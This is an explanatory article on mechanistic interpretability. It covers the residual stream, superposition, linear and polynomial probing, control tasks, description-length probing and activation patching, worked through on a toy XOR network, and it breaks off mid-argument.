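# Mechanistic interpretability methods and the limits of probing for learned representations

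## What it means for a neural network to represent its input

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs, by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Anyone with a copy of a network can record all of these numbers, change some, and continue the computation with the changed values, which no neuroscientist can do with a whole brain. It is harder to determine what the numbers mean. Researchers commonly call them the network's internal representations of its input. This can mean only that the numbers vary with the input, or it can mean that they stand for some fact about the input and that the output depends on them for that reason.

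### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary from one input to the next. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input. A single unit of a layer is called a neuron, and the activations of a layer's d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

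Language models are nearly all transformers, a design with one peculiarity that matters a great deal for interpretation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. From then on it keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If h_0 is the token's starting vector, the stream after layer L is

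h_L = h_0 + (the sum of everything that layers 1 to L have added at that position).

Each layer adds to the stream through attention heads and a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including it, uses those weights to average vectors derived from the positions' streams, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by one set of weights, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another set, and adds the result back to the stream.

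Components only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later component writes its negative. A vector recorded at layer 20 can therefore contain information from layer 3 that no component after layer 5 uses. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), it is still mostly unknown which of these components use what others have written.

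### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the gender of a noun. The simplest encoding would use one neuron per feature, and some neurons fit this pattern fairly well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found, for example, a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, each tuned to its own orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to inspect coordinates one at a time in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space, and the weights that connect to it to match, would change the coordinates but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same.

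Hence the interest in directions. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives one number. (A neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis.) The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths x_1, x_2, ... on some input, and directions W_1, W_2, ..., then the activation is

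x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ...

The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. The standard example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The main argument for expecting linear representations in general is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can read a feature stored along a direction with one multiplication.

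*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. Two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, provide a counterexample to the strong version because they arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes a plane rather than a line. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The survey proposes that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The choice of feature can determine whether the claim holds. In a transformer that other researchers had trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear methods did rather poorly at recovering whether a square held a black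 or a white piece, but recovered almost perfectly whether it held the current player's or the opponent's piece.

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly encodes far more than d features. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. It represented more of them when they were sparse, meaning usually zero.

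Superposition causes interference between features. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a projection of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbouring direction. Subtracting a small constant and applying a ReLU can remove a false reading of that size, but only when few features are active together, which is why sparsity matters. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

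### When an activation counts as a representation

This vocabulary does not settle when an activation represents something. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the existing answers into three levels. On the loosest, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter definition requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the rest of the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use it. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, illustrates the difference between the last two. A simple decoder can tell from brain scans of this area whether someone is looking at a face. Evidence that the brain uses this activity comes instead from electrical stimulation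 of the area, which produces face-like percepts, and from damage to it, which impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a working definition that many neuroscientists share and credits it to the philosopher Rosa Cao. Activity represents some content insofar as one can reliably decode the content from it, and changing the activity changes the system's behaviour accordingly. Reactivating a pattern that represents a stimulus should therefore produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent.

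Interfering with a network almost anywhere changes something, so a causal effect alone is weak evidence of what the activity there represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey. Neuroscientists have known about its causal role for decades but still disagree about what exactly its activity represents.

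*Readout Representation* (2025) instead defines a representation by what one can recover from the activations, whatever input produced them. The network doesn't have to use the recovered information. This definition is sensible for measuring how much information a layer holds, but less helpful for explaining why a network gave the answer it did.

The working definition is also incomplete, because "reliably decode" does not specify the decoder. With a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects, and Baker and colleagues point out that the rest of the visual system is such a decoder. Interpretability researchers usually decode with a probe, a small model trained on frozen activations to predict a chosen property. Whether a property is decodable therefore depends on the kind of probe used.

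So the question "does the network represent X here?" is better split into four:

1. Is the information present? That is, could any decoder at all recover X from these activations?
2. In what form? X might lie along a direction, or round a circle, or be recoverable only through some elaborate function.
3. Is it used? If one changes the activations so that they encode a different value of X, does the output change to match?
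4. How was it computed? Which components produced it, and from what?

An answer to one of these questions rarely answers another, except that a network cannot use information that is absent. Lee and colleagues complain that writers on the linear representation hypothesis often confuse the second and third questions, citing evidence that a feature is linearly decodable to support claims about what the model does with it.

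### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network keeps the four apart. Its inputs are three independent random bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first hidden layer copies them:

h = (a, b, c)

The second hidden layer has two neurons:

u1 = ReLU(a + b)

u2 = ReLU(a + b - 1)

The output is u1 - 2*u2. The third coordinate of h has no outgoing weight, so c has no effect beyond the first hidden layer. That leaves four cases.

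| a | b | u1 | u2 | Output: u1 - 2*u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The "exclusive or" function, written a XOR b, outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Olah and colleagues report circuits in image models that implement XOR over visual features.

Projecting h onto the direction (0, 0, 1) returns c exactly, yet changing c from 0 to 1 never alters the output, whatever a and b are. A probe on h would find c as easily as it finds a, although of the two, only a affects the output. On Lampinen and colleagues' definition, h represents a but not c, while on the definition in *Readout Representation* it represents both.

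Now take a XOR b. The information is present in h, because h contains a and b and they determine the answer. But no single direction of h holds it. Suppose one did. Then some weighted sum s = w1*a + w2*b + w3*c + t would be positive whenever a XOR b is 1 and negative whenever it is 0. Hold c fixed and write s(a, b). Adding up the terms gives

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),

since each side contains w1 and w2 once, and everything else twice. The left side would have to be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible.

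One layer later the difficulty is gone, because projecting (u1, u2) onto the direction (1, -2) gives a XOR b exactly. The second layer changed the form of the information without adding any. It also lost some, since c has disappeared and the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce the same activations, so later layers can't tell them apart. Baker and colleagues similarly describe the successive stages of the visual system as reformatting information that was there from the start.

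The same example shows how the criterion "decodable, and changing it changes the output" can mislead. Flipping a in h also flips a XOR b and the output. If nonlinear decoders are allowed, one could therefore conclude that h represents a XOR b, even though the network has not yet computed it at that point.

To compute its answer, the network uses u1 to count the ones among a and b and u2 to detect when both are 1, then subtracts twice u2 from u1. A different second layer would work equally well, with v1 = ReLU(a - b), v2 = ReLU(b - a), and v1 + v2 as the output. The two networks give the same output for every input but discard different information. The u layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the v layer does the reverse, so no function could translate the activations of either layer into those of the other. Lampinen and colleagues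 make this point about XOR in trained networks. Testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two designs, and finding that a XOR b lies along a direction in the second layer cannot either, because this is true of both.

### From probing to circuits

Researchers took up the four questions at different times. Barez and colleagues trace the study of what networks can represent to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work of 1969. They date the spread of probing to a series of papers on language, beginning in 2015, that tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be read off a layer's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe, applied it to a network layer by layer, and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with depth. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed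 probing in *Probing Classifiers*, it was a standard tool for studying language models, and its weaknesses were known. The circuits programme, which began in 2020, started with the weights instead. Olah and colleagues made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits (subsets of a network that carry out an identifiable computation), and that similar features and circuits recur across models. Their examples came from image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to small transformers in 2021, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from large language models.

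## How a probe works and what its accuracy measures

Researchers train a probe as they would any classifier, except that its inputs are another network's activations. That network stays frozen, so nothing the probe learns can change the activations it receives. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a property and find inputs with labels for it. For part of speech, this could be a set of sentences in which linguists have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
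2. Run the frozen network on the inputs and record the activations at one layer. With text, this usually means the vector at the position of the labelled word.
3. Set some of the labelled activations aside.
4. Fit the probe to the rest, adjusting its weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.
5. Count how often it is right on the activations set aside, and repeat for other layers.

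A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(A h + b)

The matrix A has one row per label. Multiplying by A projects h onto each row, which gives each label a score. The vector b adds a constant to each score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimises the average of -log p(correct label). With only two labels, the probe amounts to projecting h onto one direction w and predicting 1 when w·h + t is above zero. A multilayer probe, or MLP probe, adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, as in softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h)).

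Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. Many studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Probing the toy network

The toy network from the previous section computes a XOR b from three random bits. Its first layer is h = (a, b, c), and its second layer has two neurons, u1 and u2, which depend only on a and b.

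A linear probe on h predicts c perfectly. It cannot predict a XOR b perfectly, because a XOR b does not lie along any single direction of h. For each value of c, the probe misclassifies at least one of the four combinations of a and b, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A probe that predicts 1 whenever a + b exceeds one half reaches that limit, since it is wrong only when both bits are 1.

Ordinary training usually won't find even this probe. Any linear score has the same average over the inputs labelled 1 as over those labelled 0, so the training loss is lowest when every weight is zero and the probe gives each label a probability of one half. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two bits in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the bits were equal. The linear probe was right 50.1% of the time.

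The quadratic probe predicted a XOR b correctly every time. A quadratic probe can use products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves, and a + b - 2ab equals a XOR b for all four combinations of a and b. One layer later, a linear probe is enough, because that layer's activations u1 and u2 give the same values through u1 - 2*u2.

| Activations | Probe | Best accuracy on c | Best accuracy on a XOR b |
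|---|---|---|---|
| h | linear | 100% | 75% |
| h | degree 2 | 100% | 100% |
| (u1, u2) | linear | 50% | 100% |

The second and third rows have the same score for a XOR b, although the network has already computed it in the third row, while the probe does the multiplication itself in the second.

More flexible probes can do much of the computation themselves. There are 256 ways to label the eight possible inputs with zeros and ones. A linear probe on h can reproduce 104 of them, and a degree-2 probe can reproduce 254 (all but the parity of the three bits and its opposite). A lookup table can reproduce all 256, although the network's output corresponds to just one.

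### Where high accuracy can come from

The same ambiguity affects probes on real networks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe succeeds because the activations contain linguistic structure or because it has "just learned the task." If the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

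Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that identifies the word and memorises its usual tag will do well without any information about the sentence. An untrained network with random weights also preserves a good deal of information about which word it received. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that probe accuracy is not substantially higher for trained networks than for randomly initialised ones.

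Differences in the test data can also raise a probe's accuracy. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a language model saw a text during training. Some standard test sets contrast older texts, which were in the training data, with newer ones, which weren't. The two groups differ in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart. The developers of one such probe also tested it on models that another team had deliberately trained, once or twice, on some texts from a dataset. The comparison texts came from the same dataset, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.52. A positive result therefore needs a comparison with the best classifier that uses only the text.

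### The information argument

The most radical response to this ambiguity was to deny that it matters. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the property, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the representation. A probe's average value of -log2 p(correct label) on new data is an estimate of H(T | R). In expectation, this average is at least H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complicated, and there is no difference between a probe that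 learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

The argument then undermines probing itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that no function of a sentence S can contain more information about T than S does. A network's activations are a function of the sentence. If different sentences also give different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so nothing is lost either:

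I(T; activations) = I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that different inputs produce different activations, because activations are long vectors of continuous values and should almost never coincide exactly. The second layer of the toy network violates this assumption. With a perfect probe, every layer of every network that satisfies it gets the same score, even if the network's weights are random. The score measures how far sentences determine the property, which is a fact about language.

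One study measured how much context-dependent activations add in practice by training deep MLP probes in eleven languages on multilingual BERT, a transformer language model, and on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. In English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty while the fastText probe left 0.39. BERT did better than fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the total entropy.

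In the other six languages, BERT's measured advantage on part of speech was slightly negative. The true advantage can't be negative, since the BERT activations identify the word as well as its context. With a finite training set, the probes had not learned to extract all the information in the activations. So even this experiment, designed to measure information, partly measured how easily a probe could learn to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

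The theorem is correct, but it concerns only whether information is present, and for many properties of the input we already know that it is without training a probe. A probe can add evidence about the form of the information, and its limitations are useful for this. For example, a linear probe distinguishes the two layers of the toy network because it cannot multiply.

### Control tasks and selectivity

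Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe could do by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn in proportion to how common the tags really are, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "ran" happened to get the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective in every sentence. There is no linguistic pattern in these labels, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

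selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task.

One study probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, for the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
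| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but more than 21 points better on random ones, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of linguistic structure. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units widened the gap between real and random accuracy almost without lowering accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably widen the gap. On a second task, identifying the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

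Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change which one ranked higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

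That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because it implies that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that queries a language model through a prompt, with no separate classifier. Other tests in the paper indicated that this left the probe less room to learn the task by itself, yet it reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Pimentel and colleagues raised a different objection, that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

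Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut a particular probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

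### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, Alice needs -log2 p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one.

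One solution, the online code, never sends the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any predictions, at log2 K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the result to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has the whole set. If t_1 labels go in the first portion, the total is

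L = t_1 log2 K - (the sum, over later portions, of log2 p for the correct labels),

where each p comes from a probe trained only on the earlier portions. A pattern that shows up after a few examples gives a short code.

The other solution, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats the weights as uncertain, with distribution β, and adds the divergence KL(β || α) to the average number of bits needed to encode the labels, where α is a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that must take precise, unusual values require more bits.

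Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a fairly small gap. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code took 85 and 470. Accuracy and code length differed even more on ELMo's initial word vectors, which carry no context. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had a much shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Conclusions from code length also held across ten probe settings, while conclusions from accuracy depended on the setting.

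Description length is one way to measure the "ease of extraction" that the information argument leaves out. The saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information, so a short code requires the information to be present, but the code can still be long if the information is in an awkward form. The measure also depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. It doesn't always agree with selectivity. The code for the real tags is shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second (96 kilobits against 115), but selectivity was higher on the second. Unlike the code length for the real task, selectivity increases when a layer makes word identity harder to read.

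### Polynomial probes and what they miss

These remedies help researchers interpret a probe's score, but researchers still choose the kind of probe by habit. Lee and Kondor tried to derive the choice from a thought experiment. Suppose two language models give identical output scores for every input. Their internal activations may differ, but if a kind of probe works on one model, a counterpart should work on the other.

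At the final layer, the activations can't differ by much. Let h and h' be the two models' last activations, each with d numbers, and let the matrices Λ and Λ' turn them into output scores. Identical outputs mean that

Λ' h' = Λ h for every input.

If Λ' has rank d, multiplying h' by it loses no information, so we can undo the multiplication and obtain h' = M h, with the same matrix M for every input. M is invertible if Λ also has rank d and the activations h span the whole space. Allowing for constant terms gives an affine map, h' = M h + m, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space but can't bend it.

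A family of probes is stable under such maps if, for every probe on h, it also contains the probe on h' that gives the same scores. Linear probes are stable in this sense, but probes restricted to a single neuron are not, because a rotation spreads one neuron's value across many. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be simple, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements are those containing all polynomials up to some fixed degree and nothing else. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

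The second requirement excludes small MLP probes. They are stable, since their first layer can absorb any affine map, but adding two of them together generally takes a wider network, which falls outside the family. The theorem is no reason for someone who measures simplicity by the number of hidden units to give up MLPs.

Full quadratic probes are also expensive, with about 8.4 million coefficients for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Lee and Kondor mostly use a cheaper version with a single product:

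f(h) = α (v1·h + b1)(v2·h + b2) + a linear term

This is enough for the toy network, where a XOR b equals -2(a - 1/2)(b - 1/2) + 1/2.

The test case was subject–verb agreement in three Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. Linear probes trained on 30 properties of single words scored a subject and a verb, and a second probe used the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. A linear second probe reached an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.755. The single-product version reached 0.901 to 0.955, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points depending on the model. A full quadratic probe did worse than the single-product version because it overfitted.

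Two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is by definition a product of their grammatical numbers, and a large gain is expected. Lee and Kondor also paired subjects with verbs from different sentences, to stop the probe from exploiting signs that two words came from the same sentence, so the model never processed the two words together. It encoded the number of each word, and the second probe computed whether they matched, just as the degree-2 probe on h computed a XOR b. The experiment is good evidence that degree-2 probes can combine encoded features, but no evidence that the models represented agreement.

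The equivalence theorem covers only the final readout layer, where a linear map connects the activations to the output scores. Researchers do most of their probing in the middle layers, where two models with identical outputs might differ by something more complicated than an affine map. Lee and Kondor suggest that other probe families might suit those layers. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that several theoretical arguments for linear representations are also limited to the final readout layer.

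Lee and Kondor also formalise what a set of probes cannot detect. For linear probes with weight vectors w_1 to w_k, the probe-invisible subspace consists of every vector v for which every w_i·v is zero. Adding such a vector to an activation changes none of the probes' outputs. In d dimensions, k probes leave an invisible subspace of at least d - k dimensions. Probing h in the toy network for only a and b leaves the c axis as the invisible subspace.

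Probes for several properties can miss most of what a large model's activations contain about a closely related one. Lee and Kondor trained eight probes on a model with 7 billion parameters, for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harmful content. They then took a ninth probe, for privacy violations, and found that only 1.4% of its direction lay within the span of the other eight. When they transferred this probe to a smaller model using only what the eight probes could detect, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.95 using the full activations.

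### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A probe that does no better than chance may have failed because the information isn't there. One can prove this for c in the second layer of the toy network, because u1 and u2 have the same values whether c is 0 or 1, so no probe of any kind could recover c. Researchers rarely have such a proof for a trained network, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions researchers should not draw from low probe accuracy.

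A linear probe sometimes fails because the information is in the activations but isn't encoded linearly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes a small transformer trained to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. In some training runs, the network instead arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. A standard transformer has a linear output layer, so whatever that layer reads from the final activations must be available linearly. A failed linear probe is therefore more informative on the final activations than in the middle of the network, where nonlinear layers still follow.

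The choice of labels can also be wrong, as it was for the Othello network. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 62–75% to 99% when pieces were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

Sometimes a probe has too little data to learn from. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, Hai and Li (2026) analysed probes for demographic information in six language models. In the usual test, every sentence contains an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman". Linear probes then had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and all four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained a marker, and the rest were neutral with random labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models hadn't changed.

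Most of that drop is arithmetic. Let α be the fraction of sentences with a marker, and suppose that the probe separates those perfectly and gives neutral sentences scores in between. AUROC compares a random sentence from each class. The probe puts the pair in the right order unless both are neutral, in which case it is right half the time. So

AUROC = 1 - (1 - α)²/2,

which is 0.755 when α is 0.3. The remaining gap comes mainly from training the probe on a limited sample.

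When the marked classes overlap, detection is harder. Let s be the distance between their average activations, measured relative to the spread within each class, and let n be the number of held-out sentences. Hai and Li derive the smallest fraction of marked sentences that a test can reliably detect. For a weak signal it is approximately

α* = 2.05 (z_1 + z_2) / (s √n),

where z_1 and z_2 depend on how often one will tolerate false alarms and misses. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to about 2.49. If s is 1 and one sentence in ten has a marker, the test needs about 2,600 held-out sentences. With 300 it would find the signal only about one time in five. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed fractions 2 to 2.5 times as high. Below the threshold, Hai and Li argue, an auditor should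 report that the test was underpowered, and should not call the model unbiased.

A more flexible probe doesn't fix this. In Hai and Li's statistical model, no classifier can beat the best linear one. On real activations, MLP probes usually did slightly worse than linear probes, and they improved on them by more than 0.005 in only 4 of 72 settings.

Judging a weak result also requires knowing what a probe scores on data with no signal. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, treating five repeated splits of the same data as independent experiments produced "significant" results 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Braun recommends repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the probe, because methods that keep the fitted probe fixed miss part of the variation.

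The sample-size formula assumes that sentences without a marker carry no information about the label, which isn't quite true of real text. When Hai and Li applied gender probes trained on marked sentences to sentences that only named a profession, the scores separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. Their experiments avoid the problem by giving neutral sentences random labels. In an ordinary collection of text, where labels correlate with stereotypes, counting markers understates the signal, so the formula's sample size is unreliable.

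## Changing activations to test whether information is used

A probe is separate from the network, so its accuracy cannot show whether the network's output depends on the property the probe detects. To test this, researchers change some of the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

### Ablation, patching and steering

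Ablation removes a component of the network or replaces its activations with something neutral. Zero ablation sets them to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses their values from another input, picked at random. One can also ablate a direction w, by subtracting the activation's projection onto it:

h' = h - ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The projection onto w is then zero, while everything at right angles to w stays the same.

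Activation patching also takes values from another input, but the researcher picks that input because it differs from the first in some particular respect. It needs three runs:

1. Run the network on a source input and record its activations.
2. Run it on a target input and record the output.
3. Run it on the target input again, overwriting one component's activations with those from the source run, and let the later layers compute the rest.

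If the third output moves towards the source's output, the activations in question affect the answer. Barez and colleagues define the effect of replacing a component S on an input x as

effect(S, x) = M(x) - M(x with S replaced),

where M is a number computed from the output, often the difference between the scores of two possible answers. The formula covers ablation too. To compare effects across inputs, researchers often divide by the whole difference between the two runs:

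recovery = (M(patched target) - M(target)) / (M(source) - M(target))

A value of 1 means patching this one component made the output equal the source's. If the two inputs produce nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be very large or negative.

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to an activation h, giving h' = h + αv. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of input, such as polite and rude text. When α is large, h' can lie far from any activation that a real input produces.

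In the toy network from the earlier sections, h = (a, b, c), u1 = ReLU(a + b), u2 = ReLU(a + b - 1), and the output is u1 - 2*u2. The source is (1, 1, 1) and the target is (0, 1, 0).

| Copied from the source | h after the patch | u1 | u2 | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| c | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

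Copying c leaves the output at 1, and copying a changes it to 0. A linear probe finds both bits perfectly, so patching reveals a difference between them that probing misses. Copying b (last row) has no effect even though the network uses b, because b is 1 in both runs. A patch can only test what differs between the two inputs, so a null result from one pair of inputs is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a bit.

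The other interventions on *a* give different results. Zero ablation makes the output equal *b*, which is correct for half of the inputs. Mean ablation sets *a* to 0.5, so the output is 0.5 whatever *b* is, a value the intact network never produces. Steering the target along (1, 0, 0) gives an output of 1 - α, which matches the patch at α = 1 but is -2 at α = 3.

### What an intervention is evidence for

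In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. An associational claim is that A and B vary together, an interventional claim is that changing A changes B, and a counterfactual claim is that, for a particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

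The running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable at that layer. But the probe would work just as well if something else encoded in earlier layers affected both these activations and the refusal by separate routes. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, and a shared earlier cause can't be the whole explanation. This result doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new attempts to trick the model. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly complied with.

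This last question is unusually easy to study in networks, because anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues point out that the difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. An answer for one prompt also may not apply to another.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording more than the number of wrong findings.

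A common overstatement is to treat a sufficient cause as necessary. Suppose components p and q both copy a bit x, and the output is either the larger or the smaller of their two values. One can patch p in both directions between a run with x = 1 and a run with x = 0.

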